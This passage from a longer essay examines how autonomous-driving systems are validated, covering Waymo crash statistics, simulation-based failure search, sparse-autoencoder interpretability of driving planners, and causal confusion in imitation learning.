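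The baseline is still the average across all human drivers, including drunk drivers and those in old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which bodily injury claims were 92% below those of the overall driving population and 90% below those of drivers in recent car models. Newer cars therefore seem to explain little of the difference. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder comparison, but nobody records how many miles they drive. Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day, which affects crash rates.

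Another weakness is that Waymo compiles the comparison itself, although it must report the underlying crashes to the federal regulator and its methods have passed peer review. It classifies a crash as serious only after obtaining the police report, so the count of three could rise as more reports arrive. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The results therefore support claims about that operational design domain, but would provide little evidence about driving on a snowy country road.

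The reduction in crashes relative to human drivers varies by crash type. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that in an earlier comparison, over 56.7 million miles, the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. The newest figures have the same pattern. Waymo's cars had 15 such injury crashes, compared with an estimated 404 for human drivers, a reduction of 96%. For front-to-rear crashes, the reduction was only 48%, from 169 to 88. Crash counts don't explain the difference, which could come from the planner, the sensors or the behaviour of the drivers behind.

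### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate death rate, because it has not driven far enough for a statistical test. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, 271.3 million miles of human driving would lead to about three deaths. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles the formula requires. The national rate is also a poor baseline for city taxis, since it includes freeways, country roads and motorcycles.

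The category "serious injury or death" includes fatal crashes, but about three crashes are too few to show whether deaths have fallen as much as injuries. A system could be very good at avoiding common collisions and still fail in a rare situation that is usually fatal.

Defenders of behavioural validation can deal with this rarity in two ways. They can use more frequent outcomes as a guide, since a car that avoids most injury crashes probably avoids many fatal ones. They can also recreate rare events. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the human drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the kinds of crash that people already have, but driverless cars may also crash in new ways that old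 records would not contain.

Kalra and Paddock accept that some uncertainty will remain whatever methods developers use. They suggest pilot studies before widespread use, and regulations designed to change in response to new evidence. This is a reasonable policy, but the public bears some of the risk while the evidence accumulates.

### When the software changes

Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases. If a new release drives differently, the miles driven by older releases are weaker evidence about it. Treating each release as a new driver would solve that problem but leave much less data for each.

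Quartz reports that the fleet had covered more than 220 million miles by March 2026, so it drove about 50 million more by the end of June, or roughly 4 million a week. Human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. By the mileage formula, a release would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it is better than human drivers, which would take around four weeks if the whole fleet ran it. Showing a lower death rate than the national one would take well over a year, and a developer may want to change the software again long before then.

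Waymo responds that it evaluates every new version against acceptance criteria before deployment and sets out the evidence in a safety case. It uses the crash record to check whether this approval process works, not as its reason for approving a release. On this view, miles driven by earlier versions are evidence about the process, which stays in place from one version to the next.

Some evidence supports this. An early comparison, which *Where ADS Crashes Differ* also summarises, found an 80% reduction in injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The reduction is now 82% over nearly forty times the distance, even though the company has expanded to new cities and changed its software. The company has also changed how it calculates the human baseline, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

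But a bad release may barely change the average, because serious crashes are rare. Even if a release had them at the human rate, the whole fleet would be expected to have fewer than one in a week of driving. Injury crashes are more frequent, so a problem would show up in them sooner. Over the same week's driving, human drivers would have about 15 and Waymo's cars, at their usual rate, about 3. Monitoring can therefore catch a release that is worse in general much faster than one that is worse only in rare, severe situations.

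### Searching for failures in simulation

Developers can use a simulator to look for rare crashes instead of waiting for them to happen. A search program controls conditions such as the movements of other road users and the errors in the sensor readings. It tries many combinations of these and keeps the ones that lead to a crash. The program needs data only on what the car does, so it can test a neural network as readily as a decision tree.

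The crashes that such a program finds are not always useful. The program may describe a crash as a long series of numbers that no engineer can interpret, or the crash may require behaviour so strange that it would hardly ever occur. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, address both problems by searching for short descriptions of likely crashes.

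They write the descriptions in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about signals that change over time. The language combines comparisons, such as "the acceleration is at least 3 m/s²", using "and", "or" and "not". It also has the time operators "always", which means that a statement holds throughout a given interval, and "eventually", which means that it holds at least once during the interval. For example, □[0, 0.36](a = 3) means that the acceleration a is always 3 m/s² between 0 and 0.36 seconds.

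The search works as follows.

1. The program generates 1,000 random descriptions that follow the grammar of the language.
2. For each description, it draws sequences of disturbances that satisfy it. It fixes only what the description requires and draws everything else from a probability model of the surroundings.
3. It runs each sequence in the simulator. If the car crashes, the sequence scores its own probability, and otherwise it scores zero. The description's score is the average over its sequences.
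4. It creates a new set of descriptions by keeping some of the best, combining parts of others and replacing some parts at random. It repeats this for 30 generations and returns the description with the highest score.

A description scores well only if it reliably leads to a crash and doesn't require many unlikely events.

Corso and Kochenderfer first tested a car turning left across the path of an oncoming vehicle. The turning car ran a version of the Intelligent Driver Model, with added rules that predict oncoming traffic from turn signals and right of way. In each step of 0.18 seconds, the oncoming vehicle has a 97.6% chance of behaving normally, a 1% chance of braking moderately, and a 1% chance of accelerating moderately. It also has a 0.1% chance each of braking hard, accelerating hard, switching its turn signal, and changing whether it intends to turn.

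In one case, the car had time to turn before a slow oncoming vehicle arrived. The search found that the car crashed if the other vehicle accelerated hard for the first two steps, and 96.8% of simulated runs that fitted this description ended in a collision. The researchers also tried importance sampling, a standard technique that makes rare events more common in simulation. They gave all disturbances equal probability, and only 0.8% of runs ended in a collision.

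In another case, the oncoming vehicle was travelling at 20 m/s and the car should have waited. The search found that if the vehicle switched on its turn signal at the start and then went straight on, the car relied on the signal, pulled out and crashed in 99.4% of runs. In the hardest case, with a faster vehicle further away, the best description led to a crash in only 16.4% of runs, compared with 0.2% for importance sampling.

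In the second scenario, the car approached a crosswalk at 11.7 m/s from 35 m away while a pedestrian stepped out. The search controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. In both versions of the test, it found a description that led to a crash every time, compared with 13% and 8% of runs under importance sampling. When the sensors were fairly accurate, the pedestrian's movement alone was enough to cause a crash. When they were noisier, the description also included a constant error of 0.26 m/s in one component of the pedestrian's measured velocity, which made the car misjudge where the pedestrian was.

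An engineer who correctly reads the formula in these results learns that the car relies too much on turn signals. She doesn't need to inspect the car's software, so the driving system need not be readable. Here, people had written the driving rules by hand, so she could have read those too, but the search did not depend on their being readable. She can also test the next release against the same formula to check whether the fault is gone, although she would need a new search to find any faults the repair introduced.

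### Whether the simulator matches the road

Crashes occurred in 96.8% of the selected runs, but this does not mean that the car will crash that often on the road. The probability model treats each step as independent, so it gives two hard accelerations in a row a probability of one in a million. A real driver who accelerates hard, however, usually does so for longer than a fifth of a second. If one hard acceleration nearly always led to another, the probability of two in a row would be close to one in a thousand, and the estimated risk for the same car would be almost a thousand times higher.

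Simulated traffic can also favour one kind of planner, as nuPlan's original traffic seems to have favoured rule-based ones. So developers who validate a planner by its behaviour need an accurate simulator, even if the planner is readable.

Defenders answer that engineers can check a simulator against the real world. They can replace assumed probabilities with measured ones, for example by counting how often drivers signal and then go straight on. They can restage a simulated crash on a test track with a dummy vehicle, and compare predicted crash rates with the fleet's actual rates after release. The tests and monitoring in the proposed global regulation would supply data for such comparisons.

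A search like Corso and Kochenderfer's can find crashes but, unlike an SMT solver, cannot prove that there are none. There may still be a crash among the combinations it never tried, and the researchers leave good coverage of those combinations to future work. However, a solver's guarantee for a tree covers only the tree, whereas a simulation can include sensor errors and the reactions of other road users. In the crosswalk test, for example, the search found a crash that depended on a measurement error. A proof that assumed correct inputs would not have covered that crash.

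## The case for testing causes inside opaque models

A simulated crash shows that a driving network fails in some situation, but not what inside the network made it fail. To look for the cause, engineers can run the network on a recorded scene, run it again with one internal value changed, and compare the outputs.

This experiment is cleaner than a drug trial, which has to compare groups of patients because the same patient cannot receive both the drug and the placebo at the same time. A network can process exactly the same scene twice. If only the changed value differs between the two runs, it must have caused any change in the output, even if nobody can interpret the network. The experiment also seems to avoid Rudin's main objection to explanations, because it tests the network that drives the car rather than a simplified copy.

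It is hard to choose what to change inside a network. A single internal value often responds to several unrelated things, so changing it reveals little about any one of them. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard try to solve this by splitting the network's internal values into concepts that people can name, then testing those concepts by intervention.

### Splitting a layer into concepts

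The study covers two end-to-end driving models, GTRS and iPad. Both score many candidate paths and choose the best. Most of the detailed results are for GTRS, which predicts the parts of a path's score separately, such as whether the path would cause a collision, leave the road or run a red light. A combination of six GTRS variants won a challenge on the driving benchmark NAVSIM, according to *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (2025).

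Motzkus and Bernhard work on the layer just before the scoring, where the network has one list of numbers, x, for each candidate path. They train a sparse autoencoder, which is a small network that rewrites x as a combination of a limited number of patterns. Its encoder turns x into a new list, z, keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Its decoder, D, then tries to rebuild x from what is left:

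x̂ = Dz

Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x̂. Only some of the values in z can be active at once, so each tends to represent one recurring pattern, called a concept, such as a car close ahead. The version chosen for GTRS has 256 of these values, or units, and at most 64 are active at a time.

The autoencoder's concepts come without names, so the researchers interpret each unit by looking at the scenes where its value is highest and judging what they have in common. They also group units that tend to be active together, and make heat maps of the parts of the image that influence each unit, although they warn that these maps can mislead. One unit responds to yellow road markings at left turns. Several respond to a car ahead, and differ in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour.

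They also switch off whole inputs. When they removed iPad's rear camera, none of the units changed, so the model appears to ignore what is behind the car. The scoring in *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, may explain why. It does not hold a car responsible when another vehicle hits it from behind, so using the rear view does little to improve a model's score. An engineer would want to know this before putting such a model on the road, and can find it out without understanding the rest of the network.

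### Measuring what a concept does

The next step is to connect the concepts to the scores. Let f be one of the network's outputs, such as its score for obeying traffic lights. Testing every unit in every scene would take too much computation, so Motzkus and Bernhard begin with an estimate called attribution patching:

αᵢ = (∂f/∂zᵢ)(zᵢ − z̄ᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the value of unit i in a scene and z̄ᵢ is its average over the data set. The first factor is the slope, or how fast the output changes when the unit changes slightly. The second is how far the unit's value in that scene is from its average. Their product estimates how much the output would change if the unit moved between its average and its present value.

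The estimate can be badly wrong if the slope is not constant. Suppose a score falls by 0.2 as a concept's value rises from 1 to 2, then stays flat. In a scene where the value is 3, the slope is zero, so the estimate is too. But setting the concept to its average of 1 would raise the score by 0.2.

The researchers therefore use attribution patching only to make a shortlist, which is twice as long as the number of concepts they want to keep. They test everything on it by activation patching:

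Iᵢ = average of |f(z) − f(z with zᵢ set to z̄ᵢ)|

To measure a concept's effect, they compute the output, set that concept to its average while leaving the others alone, and compute the output again. The effect is the size of the difference, averaged over scenes. They discard effects that are small compared with the largest one on the same output. The remaining links form a diagram, called a circuit, that connects concepts to parts of the score.

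The "car ahead" units affect every part of the score in their circuit. As an engineer would hope, they had a much stronger effect on the collision scores for paths likely to hit the car ahead. But one of them, unit 58, also affects the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to the network partly relying on the car as a sign of the light, because a close car ahead in the training data often means that a junction or traffic light is nearby.

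The intervention proves that changing unit 58 changes the traffic-light score in the scenes tested, but whether the network has learned a false cause depends on what the unit responds to. If it responds to queues at traffic lights, its effect on the traffic-light score makes sense. The researchers computed this circuit from the ten scenes that activate each unit most, and both the unit's given name and this alternative could fit ten scenes. Telling them apart would require scenes with a car ahead but no junction, and scenes with a junction but no car.

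Testing concepts one at a time can also miss causes. If either of two concepts is enough to make the network brake, suppressing either one alone changes nothing, so an experimenter might conclude that neither matters. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that their "car ahead" units contain partly redundant information, so this could happen in GTRS.

### Suppressing harmful concepts

The study's most striking result comes from switching off three concept units. Unit 177 had a negative influence on several parts of the score, and units 59 and 71 were closely correlated with unit 177. The researchers set all three to zero in every scene, had GTRS choose its paths again and scored them with the benchmark's own program. The overall score, called EPDMS, runs from 0 to 1.

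| Measure | With the autoencoder | After suppressing three units | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score (EPDMS) | 0.496 | 0.593 | +0.096 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 | +0.130 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 | +0.070 |
| Keeping a safe time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 | +0.066 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 | +0.054 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.000 |
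| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 | −0.100 |

This edit changed the network's behaviour without retraining. That weakens one argument for decision trees, which is that engineers can edit a tree but have to retrain a network. But the edit is much less precise than changing one leaf of a tree, because it affects every scene in which any of the three units would have been active.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from removing something harmful. GTRS scored 0.524 without an autoencoder, so the improvement over the original model is 0.069. Adding the autoencoder lowered the score to 0.496, even though it reproduces 99.5% of the variance in the layer. Other autoencoders of the same type, with different sizes and settings, gave scores between 0.418 and 0.552 with nothing suppressed. An autoencoder's copying errors alone can therefore change the score by about as much as suppressing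 the three units did. Motzkus and Bernhard do not report the score after suppressing three randomly chosen units, which would have been a useful comparison.

Rudin's objection therefore still applies, though less strongly. The experiments test a network in which an imperfect copy has replaced one layer, and the altered network drives differently from the original. The researchers gave up some performance by choosing a smaller autoencoder over the one that scored 0.552, because the smaller one's units corresponded more clearly to the car's speed, acceleration and driving command.

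The researchers also do not name the three suppressed units. They chose the units for their effects on the scores, and someone could have made the same improvement without any idea what the units represent. The improvement is therefore useful engineering but weak evidence that people understood what the network had learned.

### What a higher benchmark score means

After the change, GTRS made less progress along its route and did better on almost everything else. This exchange tends to raise EPDMS, which *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten et al., 2025) defines as a weighted average multiplied by several penalties. Progress accounts for 5 of the 16 weight points in the average, so a loss of 0.10 in progress lowers the average by only about 0.03, whereas leaving the drivable area usually reduces a scene's score to zero. A more cautious planner can therefore score higher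 even if it interprets the traffic no better.

The test is also short. In the version of NAVSIM that Cao and colleagues describe, the model sees a scene once and commits to a path for four seconds. Other vehicles react to the car according to the Intelligent Driver Model, while pedestrians repeat their recorded movements. The model gets no new images during those four seconds, so it cannot correct a mistake or be misled by the mistake's consequences. A second stage restarts the test from several nearby positions, using images generated in advance, and gives most weight to the positions closest to where the car's first path ended. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes this version as closer to closed-loop testing, in which each action affects what the model sees next. The original NAVSIM had neither a second stage nor reacting traffic.

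Cao and colleagues scored 83 planners with their method and in a closed-loop simulator. The method's scores accounted for about 80% of the variation in the simulator's scores, compared with 70% for the best one-stage test. This is good evidence that NAVSIM can rank planners. However, the planners received the true positions of other road users, and the researchers left out the traffic-light part of the score because the simulator did not support it. The comparison is therefore not evidence that NAVSIM can be used to judge the suspected shortcut in unit 58. GTRS already had a near-perfect traffic-light score, so the benchmark could hardly have detected an improvement anyway.

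*Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) gives a stronger reason for caution. It describes a planner that cannot see the current scene and instead receives stored information from earlier drives at the same location, along with the car's speed, acceleration and driving command. This planner scored 45.0 out of 100 on the newer version of NAVSIM, compared with 46.7 for the same planner with cameras. In a detailed analysis of its behaviour on the older version, it drove more cautiously, which helped it avoid collisions over such a short test. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with longer routes, it successfully completed only 9.5% of routes, compared with 30.5% for the planner with cameras.

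The modified GTRS may have improved in the same way, by driving more slowly. That might not explain everything, since its largest gain was in staying within the drivable area, and the study's examples show it keeping to its lane more often. A closed-loop test would help settle this.

### Changing the scene instead of the concept

Engineers can also intervene on whole objects in the image, such as by adding a pedestrian, instead of changing a single pixel. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) did this with a planner that uses one front camera. They used an image-editing model to turn green lights red or add stop signs or pedestrians, while keeping the car's past motion and route instruction the same. In one scene, turning the light red changed the planner's output from driving on to a full stop.

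This is direct evidence of a causal link from the picture to the path, and it does not require anyone to name an internal concept correctly. However, the edit must change only what the experimenter intended. If the editing model also darkens the road or blurs a nearby car, the planner may be responding to that instead, a problem Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge.

They then tested whether the edits change braking through the internal concepts. For each edit, they selected the concepts that responded most, raised each one directly and measured the change in braking. If a concept helps the planner stop for a stop sign, it should become more active when the sign appears, and raising it directly should increase braking. The two changes were in the same direction in 61% of cases, compared with about half expected by chance. The correlation between their sizes was 0.172, so a concept's response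 to the edit accounts for only about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking.

Gagvani and colleagues call this alignment moderate, but it seems weak as a basis for validating a car. A unit can respond reliably to stop signs and still have little effect on whether the car stops. Many of the concepts also depend mainly on inputs other than the image. The image, alone or combined with the route instruction and the car's past motion, accounted for about a third of the variation in the concepts, and the rest came from the route and motion without the image. The researchers did not test any of these interventions in closed-loop driving.

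### Whether the concepts are stable

Someone who repeats such a study may not find the same concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks. It reports that when researchers train the same kind of autoencoder twice on the same data, changing only the random starting point, often fewer than half of the concepts match. Common and clear concepts tend to reappear, while rare ones vary. Most of the evidence on autoencoders comes from language models, so the figures for driving networks may differ. If the pattern is similar, the least reliable concepts would be those for rare situations, which matter a great deal for safety.

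One reason to test causes is that the same internal values can have several correct descriptions. Suppose two values in a layer are (2, 2). One autoencoder has learned the patterns (1, 0), which people call "car ahead", and (0, 1), which they call "red light", so it describes the values as two of each. Another has learned the single pattern (1, 1), "queue at a red light", and describes the values as two of that. Both reconstructions are exact, and nothing in the layer determines which description is true. Yet suppressing "car ahead" in the first changes the values to (0, 2), while suppressing "queue at a red light" in the second changes them to (0, 0).

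Barez and colleagues recommend three checks before treating a concept as a real part of how a network works. Removing the concept should remove the corresponding behaviour (necessity), activating it alone should produce the behaviour (sufficiency), and its effects should match its name without extending to other things (specificity). Activation patching in the GTRS study provides evidence about necessity. The study does not test sufficiency, and the wide influence of the "car ahead" units raises doubts about their specificity. Gagvani and colleagues raised concepts by hand, which comes closer to testing sufficiency, and their results were mixed.

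### What sampled scenes leave out

More basically, supporters of transparent models object that patching covers only the scenes someone tried, whereas the proof about the braking tree covered every speed and gap that could reach the leaf. The objection would apply even if every concept were stable and correctly named.

By the mileage formula from the previous section, if engineers patch a concept in 10,000 independent scenes and the car's decision never changes, they can claim with 95% confidence that the patch would change the decision in fewer than about 3 scenes in 10,000. A car that meets a new scene every ten seconds could still meet such a case about once every nine hours. Real data sets provide weaker evidence because many of their scenes come from the same drive or place. Averaging can also hide rare effects. A concept that changes a score by 0.5 in only one scene in a thousand has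 an average effect of 0.0005, so the researchers' procedure would probably discard it.

Some interpretability researchers agree that this is a serious gap. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, argue that current tools cannot support rigorous claims about causal necessity, or guarantee anything about what they miss. They want to adapt renormalisation, a set of methods that physicists use to work out which small-scale details they can ignore when describing a system at a larger scale. Let c be the concepts that an engineer keeps in her description of a network, r everything she leaves out, and O the output she cares about. The guarantee they want has roughly this form:

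|O(c, r) − O(c, r′)| ≤ ε for all allowed r and r′

Once the main concepts are fixed, changing the neglected details can move the output by at most a small amount, ε. An engineer with this guarantee would not need to sample those details, because the bound would cover the worst case.

The GTRS results show why a good reconstruction cannot replace this bound. The autoencoder missed only 0.5% of the layer's variance, but replacing the layer with its reconstruction changed enough of the chosen paths to lower the benchmark score by 0.028. Greenspan and colleagues present their proposal as a research agenda and expect such guarantees to hold first in toy models and under restricted conditions.

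Those who favour intervention can reply that the proof about the tree covers every gap and speed but no camera images. For end-to-end driving, where Kuznietsov and colleagues found no interpretable-by-design method, the choice is between experimenting on an opaque network and leaving its insides unexamined. Experiments can also find a fault without covering every scene. If the car fails to stop for a pedestrian in one edited image, that is enough to send the model back to its developers.

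Defenders of transparency accept that these tests are useful for debugging, but a safety case also needs evidence about scenes that nobody has tested. Some researchers try to provide that evidence by proving properties of the network, which takes far more computation than proving them for a small decision tree. Others build named concepts into the planner before training, so that nobody has to guess afterwards what its units represent.

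## Whether the causes in the model are the causes on the road

A planner can have short rules and plainly named variables and still act on a signal that has nothing to do with danger.

### A tree that never starts to brake

Suppose an engineer wants a decision tree that copies a careful human driver. Ten times a second, a logger records the gap to the vehicle ahead, the closing speed, whether the brake lamp on the dashboard is lit, and whether the driver is pressing the brake. The lamp turns on or off a tenth of a second after the driver presses or releases the pedal.

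In ten minutes, the logger takes 6,000 readings and the driver brakes 30 times, for two seconds each time. The rule "brake if the lamp is lit" is wrong only at the first reading after the driver starts braking and the first reading after the driver stops. That makes 60 errors, so the rule matches 99% of the readings. A rule based on gap and speed would probably match fewer, because people don't always brake at the same distance. An algorithm that chooses the test with the best fit will therefore choose the lamp.

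The resulting tree is easy to read. If the engineer switches the lamp on and keeps the gap and speed fixed, the output changes from "hold speed" to "brake", so the lamp has a causal link to the output. A solver could quickly prove that the car brakes whenever the lamp is lit.

Now let the tree drive. Write aₜ = 1 if the car brakes at reading t and aₜ = 0 if it does not. The lamp shows the previous action and the tree copies the lamp, so

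aₜ = aₜ₋₁ = … = a₀

The car starts with its brakes released (a₀ = 0) and never brakes. More recordings of human driving would not reveal the fault, because in those recordings a human pressing the brake still turns on the lamp. The lamp also violates one of Cheng and colleagues' conditions for a model's causes to match real ones, because it is a consequence of the braking that the tree has to predict.

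### The original experiments

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, introduced the problem with a similar example of a brake light. Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce an expert's recorded actions. Earlier researchers had noticed that driving models sometimes got worse when they received more information, but had not traced this to the models mistaking what caused the expert's actions.

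De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in five tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), controlling a simulated one-legged robot (Hopper), and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In each task they trained two neural networks of the same design on the same demonstrations, but one also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a digit drawn on the game screen. Both networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations they had not seen. When the networks performed the tasks themselves, the one given the previous action needed far more demonstrations to match the other, or never matched it. In Pong it predicted the expert's actions better than the other network but played worse.

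The same pattern appeared in earlier results from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A driving model that received the car's past path predicted the expert's actions better than one that did not. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other model. This evidence is less direct, because nobody had planted a misleading signal or identified the one that the model used. The collision averages also have wide margins.

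To repair the fault, de Haan and colleagues trained a single network to work with any subset of its inputs, by switching inputs off at random during training. They then searched for the right subset in one of two ways:

1. They let the network act with different subsets, recorded the total reward from each run, and estimated how much each input helped or hurt.
2. They found the situations in which different subsets led to the most different actions, and asked the expert what to do there.

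In the lamp example, the subsets would disagree when the lamp is off and a lorry is close. If the expert answers "brake", that counts against the lamp as the cause of braking.

Both methods identified the correct inputs in MountainCar and Hopper, and the first needed only tens of runs. In the Atari games, the first method restored performance in Pong and UpNDown to the level of a network trained without the digit, and improved it in Enduro. The second method, asking the expert, did not work in those games. The repair was less effective when the researchers scrambled MountainCar's inputs so that each number mixed several quantities. This result gives some support to readable models, since a false cause is easier to remove when it has its own input.

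These results are dated and came from small models. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that the researchers had added the misleading signal themselves. De Haan and colleagues also acknowledge that they had tested the repair only in synthetic settings. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues later proposed a repair that requires no expert answers or rewards, only control over the state in which a run starts, but they too demonstrated it on simple control tasks. Developers would have to try out subsets in simulation, because some of the resulting policies would drive dangerously in a real car. Even a successful repair finds only what the expert responds to, and experts can be wrong about what is dangerous.

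### Tests on current driving models

*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) describes causal confusion as an open challenge for end-to-end driving. Look lists three signals that learned planners rely on: the expert's previous action, the car's own speed and the target point on the route.

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, looked for a different false lesson, that cars normally go straight. About 75% of the scenes in nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, show straight driving. The paths planned by a small version of the end-to-end model VAD averaged 0.75 m from the human driver's in straight scenes and 1.07 m in turns. They take this as a sign that the model had learned to go straight by default. The evidence is weak, because turns are harder to predict anyway, and the model's planned paths led to collisions less often in turns (0.29%) than in straight scenes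 (0.48%).

In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) at the carmaker Geely test for false causes more directly. They remove detected objects from a planner's input one at a time and measure how much the planned path changes, which they call the object's influence. But a large influence does not show whether the object ought to matter. If drivers in the training data always slowed down near mailboxes, a planner may respond to mailboxes as strongly as to pedestrians.

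The researchers therefore calculate a second number, ρ, for how plausible it is that the object could affect the car. It depends on whether the object is in the car's path, how soon the two would collide, what kind of object it is and how confident the detector is. Leaving out some refinements, the score for a false cause is

I × (1 − ρ)

They tried this on 400 artificial scenes with a simple planner they had built to brake for mailboxes in all weather and for billboards in sunshine. Mailboxes had a higher average influence than pedestrians (0.84 versus 0.74) but a much lower average plausibility (0.06 versus 0.82). These averages give a score of 0.79 for a mailbox and 0.13 for a pedestrian, and the method flags anything above 0.5.

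When Guo and colleagues flagged objects by influence alone, only 34% of the flagged objects were false causes. When they used both numbers, 95% were, and they found 89% of all the false causes. They also looked for influence that changed with the weather, on the theory that real causes work everywhere. This test found only 20% of the false causes and missed the mailboxes, which affected the planner in every kind of weather.

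They then examined SparseDrive, a real end-to-end planner, on 81 frames from nuScenes. Objects that could plausibly matter moved the planned path 9.5 times as much, per object, as objects that could not. But in some frames, an apparently irrelevant object moved the path as much as an actual hazard did. Removing the flagged objects changed the standard measure of planning error by less than 0.1 m, so a developer watching that measure would not have noticed the false causes.

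Nobody knows which objects mattered in those real frames, so the result depends on how accurate the plausibility score is. The score is a set of readable rules, and these can miss an object that matters. For example, a child standing still on the kerb is neither in the car's path nor on course to hit it, so ρ is zero. If the planner slows down for the child, as a careful driver would, the method could count that as a mistake.

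### When a reader notices the mistake

Supporters of transparency can reply that nobody would put the lamp tree in a car, because anyone who read it would see what was wrong. Their best evidence for this comes from medicine.

In the 1990s, a large healthcare project compared models that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate model, made of readable rules, had learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that this was a true pattern in the records. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model to send them home would have put them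 in danger.

The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. Although the team knew several ways to remove it, they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else was wrong with them.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a more accurate kind of readable model. It adds up separate risk scores for each feature and for some pairs of features, and people can view each score as a graph. The model was slightly more accurate than the other methods they tried, including random forests, which combine many decision trees. It had also learned the asthma pattern, which an expert could remove by deleting or redrawing one graph. Two other graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

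Asthma did, in a sense, lower the risk, by getting patients into intensive care. But the model was supposed to help decide who received that care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, therefore considers the original model suitable for health insurers but in need of repair before it guides treatment. Similarly, the brake lamps on the car ahead are a good basis for predicting whether that car will keep slowing down, but the brake lamp on the automated car's own dashboard is useless for deciding when to brake, because it depends on that decision. To judge a causal link, a reader has to know what the model is for as well as what it computes.

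The lamp tree is also harder to repair than the pneumonia model, which had 56 terms and could still estimate risk without the one for asthma. Without the lamp, the tree has no rule for braking, so the engineer has to retrain it. The new tree might use another effect of the driver's braking, such as the car's own deceleration. *Aero-VPA* (2026) reports a case of this in drone flight. The learned controller had been copying the last velocity command, and when the researchers withheld that command, it relied on the measured velocity instead.

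Readers can spot a false cause only if they recognise the signal. They would see that "brake if the lamp is lit" is wrong, but could miss the same mistake in "brake if feature 17 exceeds 0.4". Even a familiar name can mislead. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, which meant nobody had measured it or staff had assumed it was normal. Someone who didn't know this could badly misread the graph.

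People reading a model also need to know its subject matter. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana recalls that people could question the asthma rule without a medical background, but that the doctors explained it. The 1990s team had doctors and readable models but did not recognise the patterns for lung disease and chest pain.

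A reader of the model is most likely to miss a false cause when it sounds sensible. Tang and colleagues describe a model trained on records in which other cars brake mostly at junctions. It might learn to slow down at junctions and then react too slowly to a car that brakes elsewhere. A reader would probably approve of a rule to slow down at junctions. To find the fault, she would have to notice that the model had no rule about braking cars.

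### Writing the causes in by hand

Engineers can specify causes in advance instead of learning them from records and checking them afterwards. In a Bayesian network, for example, the engineer draws arrows from causes to effects.

Suppose a network estimates whether a pedestrian will cross, starting from a probability of 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. The engineer draws arrows from "will cross" to two signs, "body turned away" and "not looking at the car", each of which is five times as common among pedestrians who don't cross. The diagram treats the signs as independent evidence, so a pedestrian who shows both has odds of 1/3 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/75, a probability of about 1.3%. But people whose bodies are turned away are rarely looking at the car. If the second sign adds nothing to the first, the correct odds are 1/15, a probability of about 6%. In that case the network underestimates the probability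 of crossing by a factor of almost five, even though its arithmetic is correct and easy to follow. An expert might notice the missing arrow between the two signs, but more calculation with the same diagram would not fix the error.

*Interpretable Deep Tracking* (Thérien and Czarnecki, 2022) proposes a way to build such diagrams into a neural network. The network tracks objects by matching each new detection to an object it has already seen. For each of seven possible decisions, the paper gives a structural causal model, which is a diagram with a formula for each variable. One decision is that a tracked object has become hidden. The model for this decision predicts where the object should be now. It counts the object as hidden only if the object matches no new detection, the predicted position is hidden from the sensors, and that position is within range.

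The proposed way to make the network follow the diagram is to swap a value in both, for example by replacing one object's predicted position with another's, and then train the network to give the same answer as the diagram. The experiments on concepts inside opaque models use the same kind of intervention, but this method uses it to train the network.

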